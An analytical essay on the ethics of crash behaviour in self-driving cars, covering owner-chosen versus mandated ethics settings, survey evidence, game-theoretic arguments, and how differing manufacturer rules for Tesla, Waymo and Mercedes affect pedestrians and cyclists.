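- The cars' experiences would have to differ in a relevant way, for instance if one worked among student cyclists and the other on suburban roads with hardly any.
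- The operator would have to test every car's version separately, or put versions on the road that nobody had tested.

All of this is technically plausible, and a privately owned car that adapts to its household would meet the first condition. It would probably learn much faster from its passengers than from other road users. Passengers can complain about a slow journey the same evening, and the car could record every time they took the wheel or asked it to hurry, but a cyclist frightened by a close pass has no similar way to give it feedback. A car that learned from the feedback it received would therefore tend to drift towards what its passengers wanted.

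## Rules chosen by the owner, and the case for one mandatory setting

A manufacturer could ask passengers what they want instead of leaving the car to learn it from their complaints. A personal ethics setting would let them choose how the car acts when harm is unavoidable. With a mandatory ethics setting, the state would make that choice for every car. Which is better depends partly on whether the choice mainly concerns the person in the car or the people the car might hit.

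### Millar's tunnel and the analogy with medicine

The philosopher Jason Millar argued for personal settings in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). In Millar's example, a car approaches a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can either kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar thinks this problem has no right answer that an engineer could look up and install, so it matters a great deal who has the authority to answer it.

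Medicine offers a model for letting owners choose. A patient with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether doctors should attempt resuscitation. A doctor who overrides these decisions is paternalistic, even if the doctor's judgement is good. Millar says the tunnel problem is also an end-of-life decision, at least for the passenger. A very old passenger might always rather die than kill a child, and an engineer who programs the car to protect its passenger takes that decision away from her.

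Millar wants designers to ask only about choices serious enough to justify the trouble, much as doctors presume consent in minor matters. Designers would also have to ask beforehand because, as the Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* points out, an override button is no help when the passenger has no time to react.

The proposal also bears on responsibility. In *Proxy Prudence*, Millar treats some robots as moral proxies, which act on a person's behalf, and asks whom a robot was acting for and whom it should have been acting for. If the passenger chose the setting, the car was acting for the passenger, who then bears some responsibility, whereas if the manufacturer chose it without asking, the car was acting for the manufacturer.

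The medical analogy supports only half of Millar's conclusion. A patient who refuses chemotherapy is deciding about her own life, but a passenger who selects "protect me" is also deciding about the child's life, without the child's consent. Medical ethics gives patients no right to a treatment that kills someone else. So the argument from autonomy is good when a passenger wants to accept more danger than the car would otherwise impose on her, and weak when she wants to pass danger on to someone else.

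### The ethical knob

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) describe what a personal setting might look like and how the law would treat it. Their knob has three positions. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its passengers to save others, in egoistic mode it does the reverse, and in impartial mode it minimises deaths. A parent could change the setting when a child gets in. *Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, an earlier statement of the idea, recommends that the passenger alone should have the "task (and burden)" of choosing.

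The defence of necessity can excuse a person who harms someone else to escape a serious danger they did not create. A human driver who hits several pedestrians because swerving would have been fatal may be able to use it. The person who programs a car to do the same is in no danger, and Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would accept programming that kills several people to save one. The knob is legally attractive because it gives the decision back to someone whose own life is at stake, who might be able to use the defence. The defence would cover only criminal liability, so the passenger could still owe compensation.

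I'm not sure the defence would still apply to a passenger who sets a knob before leaving home. Contissa and colleagues themselves say that it requires a present danger, and the passenger faces none when making the choice. They reply, in effect, that the passenger foresaw the danger and that it is real when the car acts. But they also hold that choosing in advance removes another excuse drivers have, the difference between killing someone and letting someone die, and a court might well think that it removes this defence too.

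The knob has no effect when the passenger is safe either way. If the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths, whatever setting the passenger chose. Even a fully customisable car would therefore need some rules that its owner did not choose.

Since real crashes involve probabilities, Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns continuously. The passenger's life gets a weight x between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets 1 − x. If swerving endangers only the passenger and staying on course endangers only the third party, the car compares

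x · P(passenger dies if the car swerves) with (1 − x) · P(third party dies if it does not)

and takes the action with the lower value. Suppose x is 0.6, so the passenger counts one and a half times as much as a stranger. If swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and staying on course a 90% chance of killing the stranger, the values are 0.30 and 0.36, and the car swerves. If the stranger's risk is only 70%, the second value falls to 0.28 and the car stays on course. An impartial car would still swerve.

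Extreme settings have worse results. A car set to count its passenger's life 99 times as much as a stranger's will kill the stranger for certain to avoid a 2% risk of the passenger's death, because 0.99 × 0.02 is larger than 0.01 × 1. In general, if the passenger's life counts k times as much, the car will accept the stranger's certain death to avoid any risk above 1/k. Contissa and colleagues leave it to each legal system to limit this selfishness, and they would hold manufacturers liable for a knob that allows illegal settings.

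They also expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings. A charge that reflects how rarely the setting matters would probably be too small to change anyone's mind, so it can't replace a legal limit. If an egoistic setting adds a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing somebody, and a death costs the insurer $2 million, the fair extra premium is $2 a year.

### Lin on choosing a victim in advance

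Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, has called adjustable settings a "terrible idea". According to Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, one of Lin's reasons is that some owners might choose on racist grounds. Another is that owners choose their settings in advance, with time to think that a driver who swerves into somebody in a panic doesn't have. Lin wrote that "premeditation is the difference between manslaughter and murder", as quoted in Stanford CIS's *Should a driverless car kill the kid or the retiree?*

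Murder seems too strong a comparison for most settings. An owner who selects "protect me" doesn't want anybody dead and can expect the setting never to matter. Buying a heavy vehicle with bull bars is a closer comparison, since it also shifts danger to strangers the buyer will probably never meet. Lin's charge is much more convincing against a menu that lets owners choose victims by age or race, or against a 99-to-1 setting, where the owner knowingly accepts a stranger's death to avoid a small risk.

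If owners can't choose the setting, the decision is still premeditated, because an engineer or a legislator makes it in advance. Millar sees it as an advantage that whoever chooses has to answer for the choice. Nyholm likewise thinks that some freedom to choose might make it easier to hold people responsible for bad outcomes. But that only works if people understand what they have chosen. Someone who taps through a menu in a hurry has hardly taken responsibility for a pedestrian's death, whatever terms of service they accepted.

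### What people said they wanted

The best-known evidence on whether owners would choose selfishly if they could choose comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which appeared in *Science* in 2016. Between June and November 2015, the researchers ran six online surveys with 1,928 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each.

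| Survey | People | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 182 | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
| 2 | 451 | Only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | With a family member aboard, the median likelihood of buying was 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises deaths and 50 for one that protects its passengers |
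| 4 | 267 | Out of 100 points shared among algorithms, the one that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 as a choice for other people's cars, and 33 as a purchase |
| 5 | 376 | Average agreement with enforcing such sacrifices by law stayed below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | The median likelihood of buying was 21 if the government required cars to minimise deaths and 59 if it did not |

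Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because people want everyone else to have a car that minimises deaths, but each is tempted to ride in one that protects its passengers. They thought regulation might be necessary but might also backfire by putting people off a safer technology. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and a rule for unavoidable-harm cases would prevent another 20. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would take 500 years to save as many lives as the delay had lost.

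These answers are old and hypothetical. Almost nobody had ridden in a driverless car in 2015, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that opinion might change. Many people who use driverless cars today hail them instead of buying them, so a question about buying one fits them poorly. The surveys also stipulated certain death, which may have made people answer more selfishly than a small risk would. In a later representative survey in Germany, Krügel showed people interactive pictures of traffic situations and asked how the car should move. Participants were willing to take some risk to benefit other road users, which suggests that the social dilemma is milder when only risks are at stake. However, they did not have to buy anything or act on their answers.

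Other evidence points towards selfishness. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a poll, reported by Millar, in which 64% said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. Nyholm describes the outcry in 2016 over the Mercedes representative's statement, later retracted, about putting owners first. He suggests that the angry people may not have pictured themselves as Mercedes owners. If so, they had the same double standard as the survey participants. He also objects that nobody asked the participants to justify their answers, and that no one could plausibly argue that other people's cars should minimise harm while their own protects them. But the surveys can still be a fair guide to what people would select in private, where they don't have to defend their choice.

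### Gogoll and Müller's argument for a mandate

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that people who care only about their own safety should want the state to take the choice away from them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People disagree about what cars should do in unavoidable-harm cases, so letting each person choose looks like a fair solution.
2. Anyone may turn out to be in the car that has to choose, or among the people it might hit.
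3. Everyone wants to lower their own chance of dying.
4. Whatever other people choose, a person is safer if their own car protects them.
5. People will therefore choose protective settings. Those who start with a self-sacrificing one will switch when they realise that others are taking advantage of them.
6. When every car protects its occupants, more people die than if every car minimised deaths, and each person's own risk is higher.
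7. No one can prevent this by changing only their own setting, so the state should prescribe one for all.

They propose the setting "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" and support it with a small model, which Pan outlines in the slides *Autonomous cars* (2022). Three people ride in two cars, one alone and two together, and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. When the cars meet in a dilemma, the occupants of one car have to die. Under the mandate, only the person riding alone dies. With selfish settings, the occupants of whichever car gets to choose survive. If each car is equally likely to be the one that chooses, one person dies half the time and two die the other half, an average of 1.5. Each person's chance of dying is therefore one in three under the mandate and one in two without it.

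A slightly different example shows the temptation to cheat. Suppose every dilemma sets one occupant against two bystanders, and everybody is equally likely to fill any of the three roles. Over a year, a person is then twice as likely to be a bystander in a dilemma as to be the occupant. If we take the chance of being the occupant as one unit, the person's risk of dying is:

| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their occupants |
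| --- | --- | --- |
| **My car minimises deaths** | 1 | 3 |
| **My car protects me** | 0 | 2 |

If all cars minimise deaths, I die only when I am the occupant, so my risk is 1. If only my car is selfish, it saves me when I am the occupant and other people's cars save me when I am a bystander, so my risk is 0. If all cars are selfish, I am safe as the occupant but die as a bystander, so my risk is 2. If only my car minimises deaths, I die in any role, so my risk is 3.

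A selfish setting cuts my risk by one unit in either column. Everyone else has the same reason to choose it, so we all end up with a risk of 2 when we could all have had a risk of 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In a population of a million with ten such dilemmas a year, 20 people a year would die under selfish settings and ten would die under the mandate. A campaign for kinder settings would not help much, because each person it persuaded would then face the highest risk in the table.

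### Equal numbers and unequal lives

The argument depends on bystanders outnumbering occupants. With n bystanders for each occupant, my risk is n times as high if all cars are selfish as it is if all cars minimise deaths. When n is 1, one person dies either way, so universal selfishness causes no extra deaths and a mandate would only change who dies. Only 23% of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants approved of sacrificing the passenger for a single pedestrian. If the occupants outnumber the bystanders, a selfish car and a car that minimises deaths do the same thing.

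The number of lives a mandate would save therefore depends on the mix of dilemmas. If nine in ten dilemmas set one life against one, and the rest set one occupant against two bystanders, an average of 1.1 people would die per dilemma if every owner chose the selfish setting, instead of 1. This difference is a reason for a mandate, but a much weaker one than the doubling in the table.

The argument regains some of its force when the risks are unequal. In the 99-to-1 example, one life is at stake on each side, but the selfish car causes a certain death to avoid a 2% chance of one. If everyone is equally likely to be the passenger or the stranger, fifty times as many people die in these situations when all cars are selfish as when all are impartial, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Nearly every real decision involves unequal risks, so Gogoll and Müller's case may be stronger for ordinary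 driving than for the dilemmas they wrote about.

The assumption that everyone is equally likely to fill any role causes more trouble. If all cars are selfish, someone who always rides and is never a bystander has a risk of 0, and a mandate can only raise it. Someone who never rides has the opposite interest. In the one-against-two example, a person gains from the mandate only if they are a possible bystander often enough that their risk in that role exceeds their risk as an occupant. Very few people would be at either extreme, since people in other cars can be bystanders too, but a commuter who drives everywhere and a pensioner who walks everywhere still have different interests.

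Gogoll and Müller could ask people to choose a rule without knowing how much they will ride or walk. The mandate would then win easily. But setting that knowledge aside is a requirement of fairness, and their argument was supposed to persuade people who disagree about morality by appealing only to their own safety. A commuter who asks why she should ignore what she knows about her own life needs a moral answer. A good one is that pedestrians did not agree to bear the risks of her journey.

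People can also keep an ordinary car and drive it themselves, an option the table omits. Many people in the sixth survey may have had this in mind when they turned down a regulated car. If enough people did this, the mandate would cause more deaths in ordinary crashes than it prevented in dilemmas.

Nyholm suggests a compromise in which the law sets general limits and owners choose within them, for example by picking a more altruistic setting than the law requires. This fits the remaining part of Millar's argument. An old woman who would rather die than kill a child could set her car accordingly, because her choice would not increase the risk to pedestrians, but she could not set it to save herself at the child's expense. Her setting would have to switch off when she had passengers, because they have not agreed to risk their lives.

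### Bracanović's case for no setting at all

Bracanović rejects both kinds of setting, arguing that an autonomous vehicle should have no programmed rule that lets it choose one human life over another. Germany's ethics commission raised a similar objection to offsetting lives, but Bracanović argues from both utilitarian and Kantian premises.

Bracanović argues that personal settings fail because most people would choose selfish ones. Selfish settings would result in more deaths, and they would mean treating others merely as means, which Kant forbids. A mandatory setting avoids the selfishness but transfers a life-and-death decision from the individual to the state, and it also sacrifices some people for others without their consent. A referendum would not help, since a majority can be wrong.

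The utilitarian objection to a mandate starts from the case of a doctor who could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor for organs. Most utilitarians reject this because people who knew of the practice would be afraid to enter a hospital. John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer picks donors at random from the whole population, would spread the risk more fairly, but people would still be terrified. Bracanović thinks a mandatory setting is similar, because it kills people who happened to cross a certain street when they were outnumbered, and far more people use roads than visit hospitals.

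These comparisons leave out a difference that the trolley problem made famous. The doctor needs the visitor's body to save the five patients, but when a car swerves away from five people and hits one, the five would have been just as safe if that person had not been there. In most selfish crashes, too, the passengers would be just as safe without the victim, so it is doubtful that these crashes use anyone merely as a means. Bracanović's own example is an exception, because the car runs someone over to stop itself from hitting a truck and so uses that person as a brake.

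The prediction of widespread fear is also uncertain, and Bracanović says the aim was to draw a parallel, not to settle what people would feel. Bonnefon and colleagues' fourth survey gives some reason to doubt the prediction. People gave the self-sacrificing algorithm as many points for other people's cars as for morality, which they would not do if it terrified them. They were reluctant to ride in such a car themselves.

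Bracanović concedes that a mandatory setting would save the most lives, but argues that cars without settings would save more than selfish ones and would avoid the moral damage that both mandatory and selfish settings cause. Whether this is right depends on what a car without a setting does. A car moving at 50 km/h follows some path even if it takes no action. Pan notes in a set of slides that the computer must have some default reaction when nobody has given it a specific order. Krügel likewise argues that cars distribute risk between road users, explicitly or implicitly, even when they follow a simple rule such as "hit the brakes".

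Suppose the default is to brake hard and stay in lane, without counting anybody. The table shows how many people die in three invented cases in which the car cannot stop in time and swerving kills whoever is beside it:

| Case | Minimise deaths | Protect occupants | Brake in lane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One occupant, two pedestrians ahead, a wall to the side | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One occupant, a wall ahead, two pedestrians to the side | 1 | 2 | 1 |
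| Three occupants, a wall ahead, one pedestrian to the side | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If only the first two cases occur, braking in lane ranks between the other rules, as Bracanović expects. If all three are equally common, braking in lane kills six people and the selfish rule kills five. So the ranking depends on how often each kind of case occurs.

The default also favours someone every time. In Millar's tunnel it saves the passenger and kills the child, as an egoistic knob would. With a wall ahead, it saves the pedestrians. Its victims are people who happened to be in the wrong place, which is what Bracanović found so objectionable about the mandate. Other defaults also favour some people over others. A planner that tries only to soften the impact, without distinguishing people from objects, will tend to steer towards the softest thing available, which may be a pedestrian. A lottery would give each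 path an equal chance, but somebody would have to program it.

Bracanović could reply that braking in lane at least involves no comparison of lives, which does seem better than choosing from a menu of ages and professions. The rule also needs less information than a count of everyone at risk, and pedestrians can predict what the car will do and try to get out of its way. But a law that banned ethics settings and left every car to brake in its lane would itself impose a mandatory setting. Its supporters would have to explain to the three people heading for the wall why that setting was better than one that took the number of people at risk into account.

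## Different moral rules from different manufacturers

Where the law prescribes no setting and the owner cannot choose one, the manufacturer decides how a car behaves around people, and manufacturers can decide differently. Public documents contain a good deal about how fast and how assertively different makers' cars drive, but almost nothing about whose safety comes first when a car cannot avoid a crash.

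### The Mercedes-Benz statement

Mercedes-Benz came closest to announcing a rule about whose life a car should save. At the 2016 Paris Motor Show, Christoph von Hugo, its manager for driver assistance and active safety, told *Car and Driver* that if a car can be sure of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car". The magazine reported this as policy for all the company's future Level 4 and Level 5 cars.

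Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, pointed out that a rule of putting passengers first would help to sell cars, but found von Hugo's reason for it more broadly persuasive. Von Hugo argued that crashes are chaotic. A car could be sacrificed to spare people outside it, but nobody knows what would happen to those people next, so the car should protect the people it has most control over, its passengers.

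Von Hugo's argument is about probability, and it does not justify always putting the occupant first. Suppose that protecting the occupant works 95% of the time and swerving to spare a pedestrian works 60% of the time. With one life on each side, protecting the occupant saves more lives on average, but with two pedestrians, swerving saves an average of 1.2 lives against 0.95. A planner that multiplies each harm by its probability already accounts for von Hugo's point, and it would sometimes swerve.

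The company soon disowned the statement. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* prints the full reply from Daimler, then the parent company. Daimler said that *Car and Driver* had misquoted von Hugo, that neither programmers nor automated systems may "weigh the value of human lives", and that German law forbids deciding for one person and against another. It also said that it had never decided in favour of occupants and that it aimed for the highest possible safety for all road users. *Car and Driver* had not heard of any error when Jalopnik asked, so it is unclear whether the company corrected a quotation or reversed a policy.

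Daimler's reply doesn't settle how its cars would divide 1.2 metres of spare road between a cyclist and an oncoming car, since "the highest possible safety for all" gives no guidance when more safety for one means less for the other. A carmaker may also have a rule that it prefers not to publish. Jalopnik explains that a luxury brand would sound monstrous if it said it put occupants first, and would be telling buyers that their own car might kill them if it said it put pedestrians first.

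### Speed profiles at Tesla and assertive driving at Waymo

Differences in driving style are much better documented than differences in moral rules. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, lists five speed profiles. On Sloth, the default, the car stays under the speed limit. Chill keeps to slower lanes, Standard matches the flow of traffic, Hurry goes faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max is faster still. According to the manual, the person at the wheel is driving at all times, so the system is driver assistance, not an automated driving system (ADS).

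According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, more assertive profiles allow a higher maximum speed, and the scroll wheel that used to set a precise speed offset now switches between profiles. Tesla's software then sets the exact speed based on the profile the driver chooses. The available profiles also vary by country. The Australian version that The Driven tested in June 2026 had four profiles, which did not include Mad Max.

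Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla about Mad Max after drivers said on social media that it could exceed speed limits. Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas, citing 58 reports of traffic violations, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those figures cover the whole driving system, so they are not evidence about Mad Max specifically.

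A newer complaint concerns Tesla's robotaxis, which an ADS drives. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that they exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. On 9 October 2026, the agency began considering whether to investigate about 1,000 vehicles. The petitioner supplied three video links, and the file lists no crashes.

Waymo changed the driving style of its own cars. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said that Waymo had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". According to the article, he said overly passive cars become disruptive, especially in a city as busy as San Francisco. One resident who used to avoid Waymos downtown, after once sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car, now takes them there. Marc Schreiber,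 a pedestrian, said he preferred the cars when they followed traffic law strictly, after a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it.

NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) also mentions abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns, which the presenter attributed to the same change in programming. That may be right, but an illegal U-turn could equally be a mistake.

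The documents support the claim that makers choose different driving styles and revise them. They don't show how much two fleets differ on a given street, because none of this evidence comes from a test in which both makers' cars met the same cyclist or pedestrian.

### Driving style and the weighing of lives

A driving style is a set of habits about speed, gaps between cars and lane changes. Weighing lives means deciding how much an injury to one person counts against an injury to another. Two makers could count every life equally and still build cars with different driving styles if one values the passenger's time more than the other does.

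The difference in style would still matter to a pedestrian. Suppose a child steps out 21 metres in front of a car that needs half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h the car just manages to stop, but at 60 km/h it hits the child at about 36 km/h. The company that chose the higher speed decided that arriving sooner was worth some extra risk, most of which falls on the child. It could have made that decision without anyone deciding that children count for less than passengers.

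The known differences between Tesla and Waymo are moral differences of a sort, but they are not evidence that the two companies rank people differently. A car that drives fast might have a planner that gives heavy weight to pedestrians' safety, and one that drives slowly might protect its occupants first in an emergency.

### Rules that fail only in combination

One way differing rules between manufacturers can cause harm is coordination failure, in which rules that work well alone work badly together. Suppose two cars meet head-on on a narrow road and both have to swerve. One maker's cars always swerve to their own right and the other's always to their own left. Because the cars face each other, both head for the same side of the road and collide. They would have missed each other if both had swerved to their own right, or both to their own left.

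A shared convention solves this problem, and it hardly matters which one. If a tenth of all cars swerve left, the rest swerve right, and cars meet at random, 18% of encounters end in a collision (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). A left-swerving car collides in nine out of ten encounters and a right-swerving car in only one out of ten, so the smaller maker has a strong reason to switch. Once everyone swerves right, no maker gains by deviating, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma among owners, where each person gains by breaking the rule that is best for all.

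Cars could also agree on a plan by radio. In *Cooperation for Ethical Autonomous Driving*, Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel (2024) simulated three cars in a line. The front car brakes as hard as it can and sends repeated warnings, some of which get lost. Without an agreement, the other two brake fully as soon as they receive a warning. If the cars have agreed on a plan, these two start braking at set times, and the middle car brakes less hard than it could. This uses up some of the spare distance in front of it but leaves more room for the car behind.

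In one favourable case, the agreement cut the risk, measured as the average severity of the crash, from 2.66 to 0.18 and raised the chance of no crash from 15% to 94%. In another, the agreement made a severe crash much less likely but gave up a 1.8% chance of avoiding a crash. An agreement can also backfire if one car waits for the agreed moment and a neighbouring car has not received the warning.

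The agreement doesn't settle whose harm counts. Sidorenko and colleagues gave the three vehicles equal priority, but their method allows other priorities, which could change the best braking force for the middle car.

### Rules that divide risk differently

The other way is unequal protection. Suppose one maker's cars pass cyclists at a distance of 150 centimetres and another's at 90. A cyclist then runs more risk on a street with more of the second maker's cars, even though the difference does not make the cars collide with each other and each fleet may be perfectly predictable.

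If every manufacturer agreed to pass cyclists at 90 centimetres, cyclists would get equal treatment but still have the same complaint, because the agreement wouldn't show what the distance should be. Agreement is good evidence that a swerving rule works, since the rule only has to make the cars miss each other. But it is no evidence that a passing distance is fair to cyclists, who took no part in the agreement.

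Many real conventions both prevent collisions and determine who has to wait. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars and Engineering Ethics*, imagine two cars of different makes side by side in heavy highway traffic. One is trying to reach the off-ramp and the other is joining from the on-ramp, so each needs the other's place. "Exiting cars go first" and "joining cars go first" would both prevent a collision, but if yielding delays a car by four seconds, the first rule puts the whole delay on people who are joining. "The heavier car goes first" would also prevent the collision, but it would be a bad rule.

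### Dilemmas that two cars share

A commentary in Project Syndicate describes a Chinese-made car and an American-made car heading for an unavoidable collision, each with its own ethical preferences, and asks which system should prevail. Perhaps neither would, because if the cars do not communicate, each follows its own rule and the outcome depends on both rules together.

Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, give a formal account of such pairs. In their example, four pedestrians are stranded on a four-lane highway, and cars *a* and *b* are approaching too fast to stop. Each can pull left, go straight, or pull right into a bus. The results are:

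| | *b* pulls left | *b* goes straight | *b* pulls right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ***a* pulls left** | Pedestrians die | *a* and *b* collide head-on | *b* hits its bus |
| ***a* goes straight** | *a* and *b* collide head-on | Pedestrians die | *b* hits its bus |
| ***a* pulls right** | *a* hits its bus | *a* hits its bus | Both hit buses |

A head-on collision kills the people in both cars. Hitting a bus kills the people in that car and some of the bus passengers.

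Under Naumov and Yew's definition, a car or group of cars faces a dilemma between several outcomes if each of its possible strategies guarantees one of them, and this would not hold if any of the outcomes were left out. Alone, car *a* can choose only between hitting its bus and not hitting it. If it doesn't hit the bus, the pedestrians die, the cars collide, or *b* hits the other bus, and *a* cannot determine which. If the cars communicate and decide together, they can choose whether the pedestrians die, the cars collide head-on, *a* hits its bus, or *b* hits the other bus, and somebody has to write a rule for this choice, which neither car had alone.

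The example also complicates the case for conventions. If both cars make the same move, left or straight, they miss each other and kill the pedestrians. If there is one person in each car, a head-on collision kills two people instead of four. Two cars programmed to minimise total deaths might therefore coordinate to crash into each other.

Naumov and Yew add von Hugo's policy, noting that the company had retracted it. They define an action's cost as the number of people inside the car that the action is certain to kill, beyond the number that no action could save. The policy sets the limit on this cost at zero. If *a* is a Mercedes, it will never pull right, because that is certain to kill its passengers. It may pull left, because that kills them only if *b* goes straight.

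Car *b*, from a different maker, has no such policy, but *a*'s policy changes *b*'s options as well. Without that policy, if *b* did not pull right, there was some chance that *a* would hit its bus and the pedestrians would live without a head-on collision, but the policy rules out that outcome.

If both cars are Mercedes and they decide together, what they may do depends on whether the policy binds each car separately or all the company's cars jointly. If it binds each car separately, the policy allows *a* to go straight and *b* to pull left, since neither move alone is certain to kill anyone in the car making it, although the two moves together kill everyone in both cars. If it binds them jointly, they must make the same move, and the pedestrians die. Naumov and Yew favour the first version. They argue that a joint policy might lead a fleet to sacrifice one Mercedes passenger to save two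 in another Mercedes, which contradicts a promise to save the person in the car.

Neither version fits well. A rule meant only to protect occupants should not permit a joint plan that is certain to kill them all. One repair would be to forbid any joint plan that sacrifices the people in one car when another plan would spare everyone in the company's cars. That decides the highway case against the pedestrians, but it gives no answer when the people in at least one Mercedes must die. The model also contains no probabilities, which real planners have to work with. Even so, it shows that a policy written for a single car is incomplete once cars can coordinate.

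### A simulation of mixed controllers

Such dilemmas are very rare, but differences in ordinary driving affect every journey. In *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic*, Le Maitre and Prorok (2020) simulated automated cars with different driving software on a cloverleaf motorway junction. They drew each car's settings, including target speed, acceleration, and the gap to the car in front, at random around an average. They widened the spread in 50 steps and ran two-minute simulations.

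One setting is close to an ethical criterion. A simulated car changes lanes if

(its own gain) + p · (the gains of the cars behind, in the new lane and the old) > a threshold

where gains are changes in acceleration and p is "politeness". A car with p = 0 ignores the others, and a car with p = 1 counts their gains and losses as much as its own. Suppose a lane change would gain the car 1 metre per second squared, cost the new follower 1.2, and leave the old follower unaffected, with a threshold of 0.2. The car moves over if its politeness is below about 0.67.

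More variety made the traffic worse. The road's maximum throughput fell by more than 10% in every case and by more than 15% in many. Cars also changed lanes more often and accelerated and braked harder. Differences in target speed accounted for about 95% of the variation in each measure. No other setting had an effect that Le Maitre and Prorok could distinguish from zero, including politeness, which varied between 0 and 1. They conclude that makers could coordinate their target speeds and keep the rest of their software secret.

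Tesla's profiles change a car's target speed, so a road shared by cars using Sloth and Mad Max has the kind of variety that caused the losses in the simulation. But the simulated target speeds could range from 40 to 100 mph, a wider spread than the profiles are likely to produce on one road, so the losses may be smaller in practice.

Differences in politeness may still matter morally. The simulation measured lane changes and acceleration as stand-ins for safety and comfort, but it counted no injuries and included no cyclists or pedestrians. An impolite car could impose many small losses on its neighbours without reducing the number of cars that get through the junction. The study provides good evidence that variety in speed disrupts traffic flow, but it doesn't show whether makers share risk fairly.

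### Human drivers and the whole traffic system

Human drivers are another source of variety, and probably the largest. They bend rules and expect others to do the same. In most of the early crashes involving automated vehicles, in 2015, a human driver rear-ended a slow automated vehicle. An automated car that obeys the law by waiting when the driver behind expects it to move increases the risk of a crash.

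One remedy is to make automated cars drive more like people, which is roughly what Waymo did. This is sensible where the human habit works as a convention, such as creeping forward at a junction to signal an intention to go, but much less so where the habit endangers other people. On a road where most drivers speed, a car that matches them reduces the variation in speed, which may improve the flow, but it also takes longer to stop for a child. The alternative is to make people drive more like automated cars, for instance by requiring speed limiters in ordinary cars. That avoids copying a bad habit, but drivers may resent it.

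Borenstein and colleagues argue that anyone who studies one car at a time will miss problems like these. Their second example is a busy junction with two makes of self-driving car, pedestrians, a motorcyclist, a cyclist, a squirrel, and a driver who is texting. The cyclist may know how one make behaves and misjudge the other. Some people may exploit a cautious car by cutting in front of it, knowing that it will brake. If they do, the most cautious maker's passengers will have the slowest journeys, and that maker will be under pressure to make its cars more assertive.

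Borenstein and colleagues consider three remedies and find problems with each:

- Common safety standards could fix such things as following distances. But cars differ in weight and brakes, so one distance may not suit them all, and fierce competitors are unlikely to agree on standards voluntarily.
- Cars could communicate with one another. Somebody would then have to set the protocol and decide which car gives way, and hackers would have a new way in.
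- A central controller could dispatch cars through each junction. It would be expensive, it might give cars priority over pedestrians, and it would need a backup for when it failed.

They also ask whether money for new road infrastructure would do more good if spent on trains. Japan's high-speed network had no reported accidental deaths in its first 50 years.

The paper's central point about coordination failures is right. Testing one car alone on a track will never reveal that one maker's cars swerve left and another's swerve right. But the paper mostly lists questions and doesn't estimate how often the problems would occur. It is also less clear that inspectors need to examine the whole system to detect unequal protection, since they can measure how closely one car passes a cyclist without other makes present.

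### The costs and benefits of variety

Cars are harder to predict when manufacturers follow different rules. A pedestrian who has learned how one company's cars drive may be wrong about another's. A car's appearance will not always show what to expect, since Tesla's robotaxis include Model Ys, which private owners also drive manually or with a speed profile. Schreiber knew the make of the car at the crosswalk but was still surprised, because the company had changed how its cars drove. Common rules would not prevent that kind of surprise unless manufacturers also had to announce changes.

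Unequal protection is the more serious moral problem. When companies operate in different cities or districts, a cyclist's safety may depend on which company operates nearby. Human drivers already treat cyclists unequally, so two fleets that are both much safer than human drivers would still be an improvement. Lowering the better fleet to the standard of the worse one would only hurt cyclists. The complaint is strongest when the company with the worse fleet could easily match the better one and has a commercial reason not to.

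Manufacturers may well have a reason to favor passengers over cyclists, since only passengers pay for the car. The Project Syndicate commentary predicts that makers will advertise cars that value the driver's life above all else, and concludes that firms have no right to compete on ethics. Waymo's change in driving style is a small example of this pressure, since the rider quoted in the newspaper benefited and the pedestrian was alarmed. But two people's experiences can't establish a trend, and a robotaxi company also has to keep regulators and city residents on its side, whereas a privately owned car can stay on the road without the approval of the cyclists it passes.

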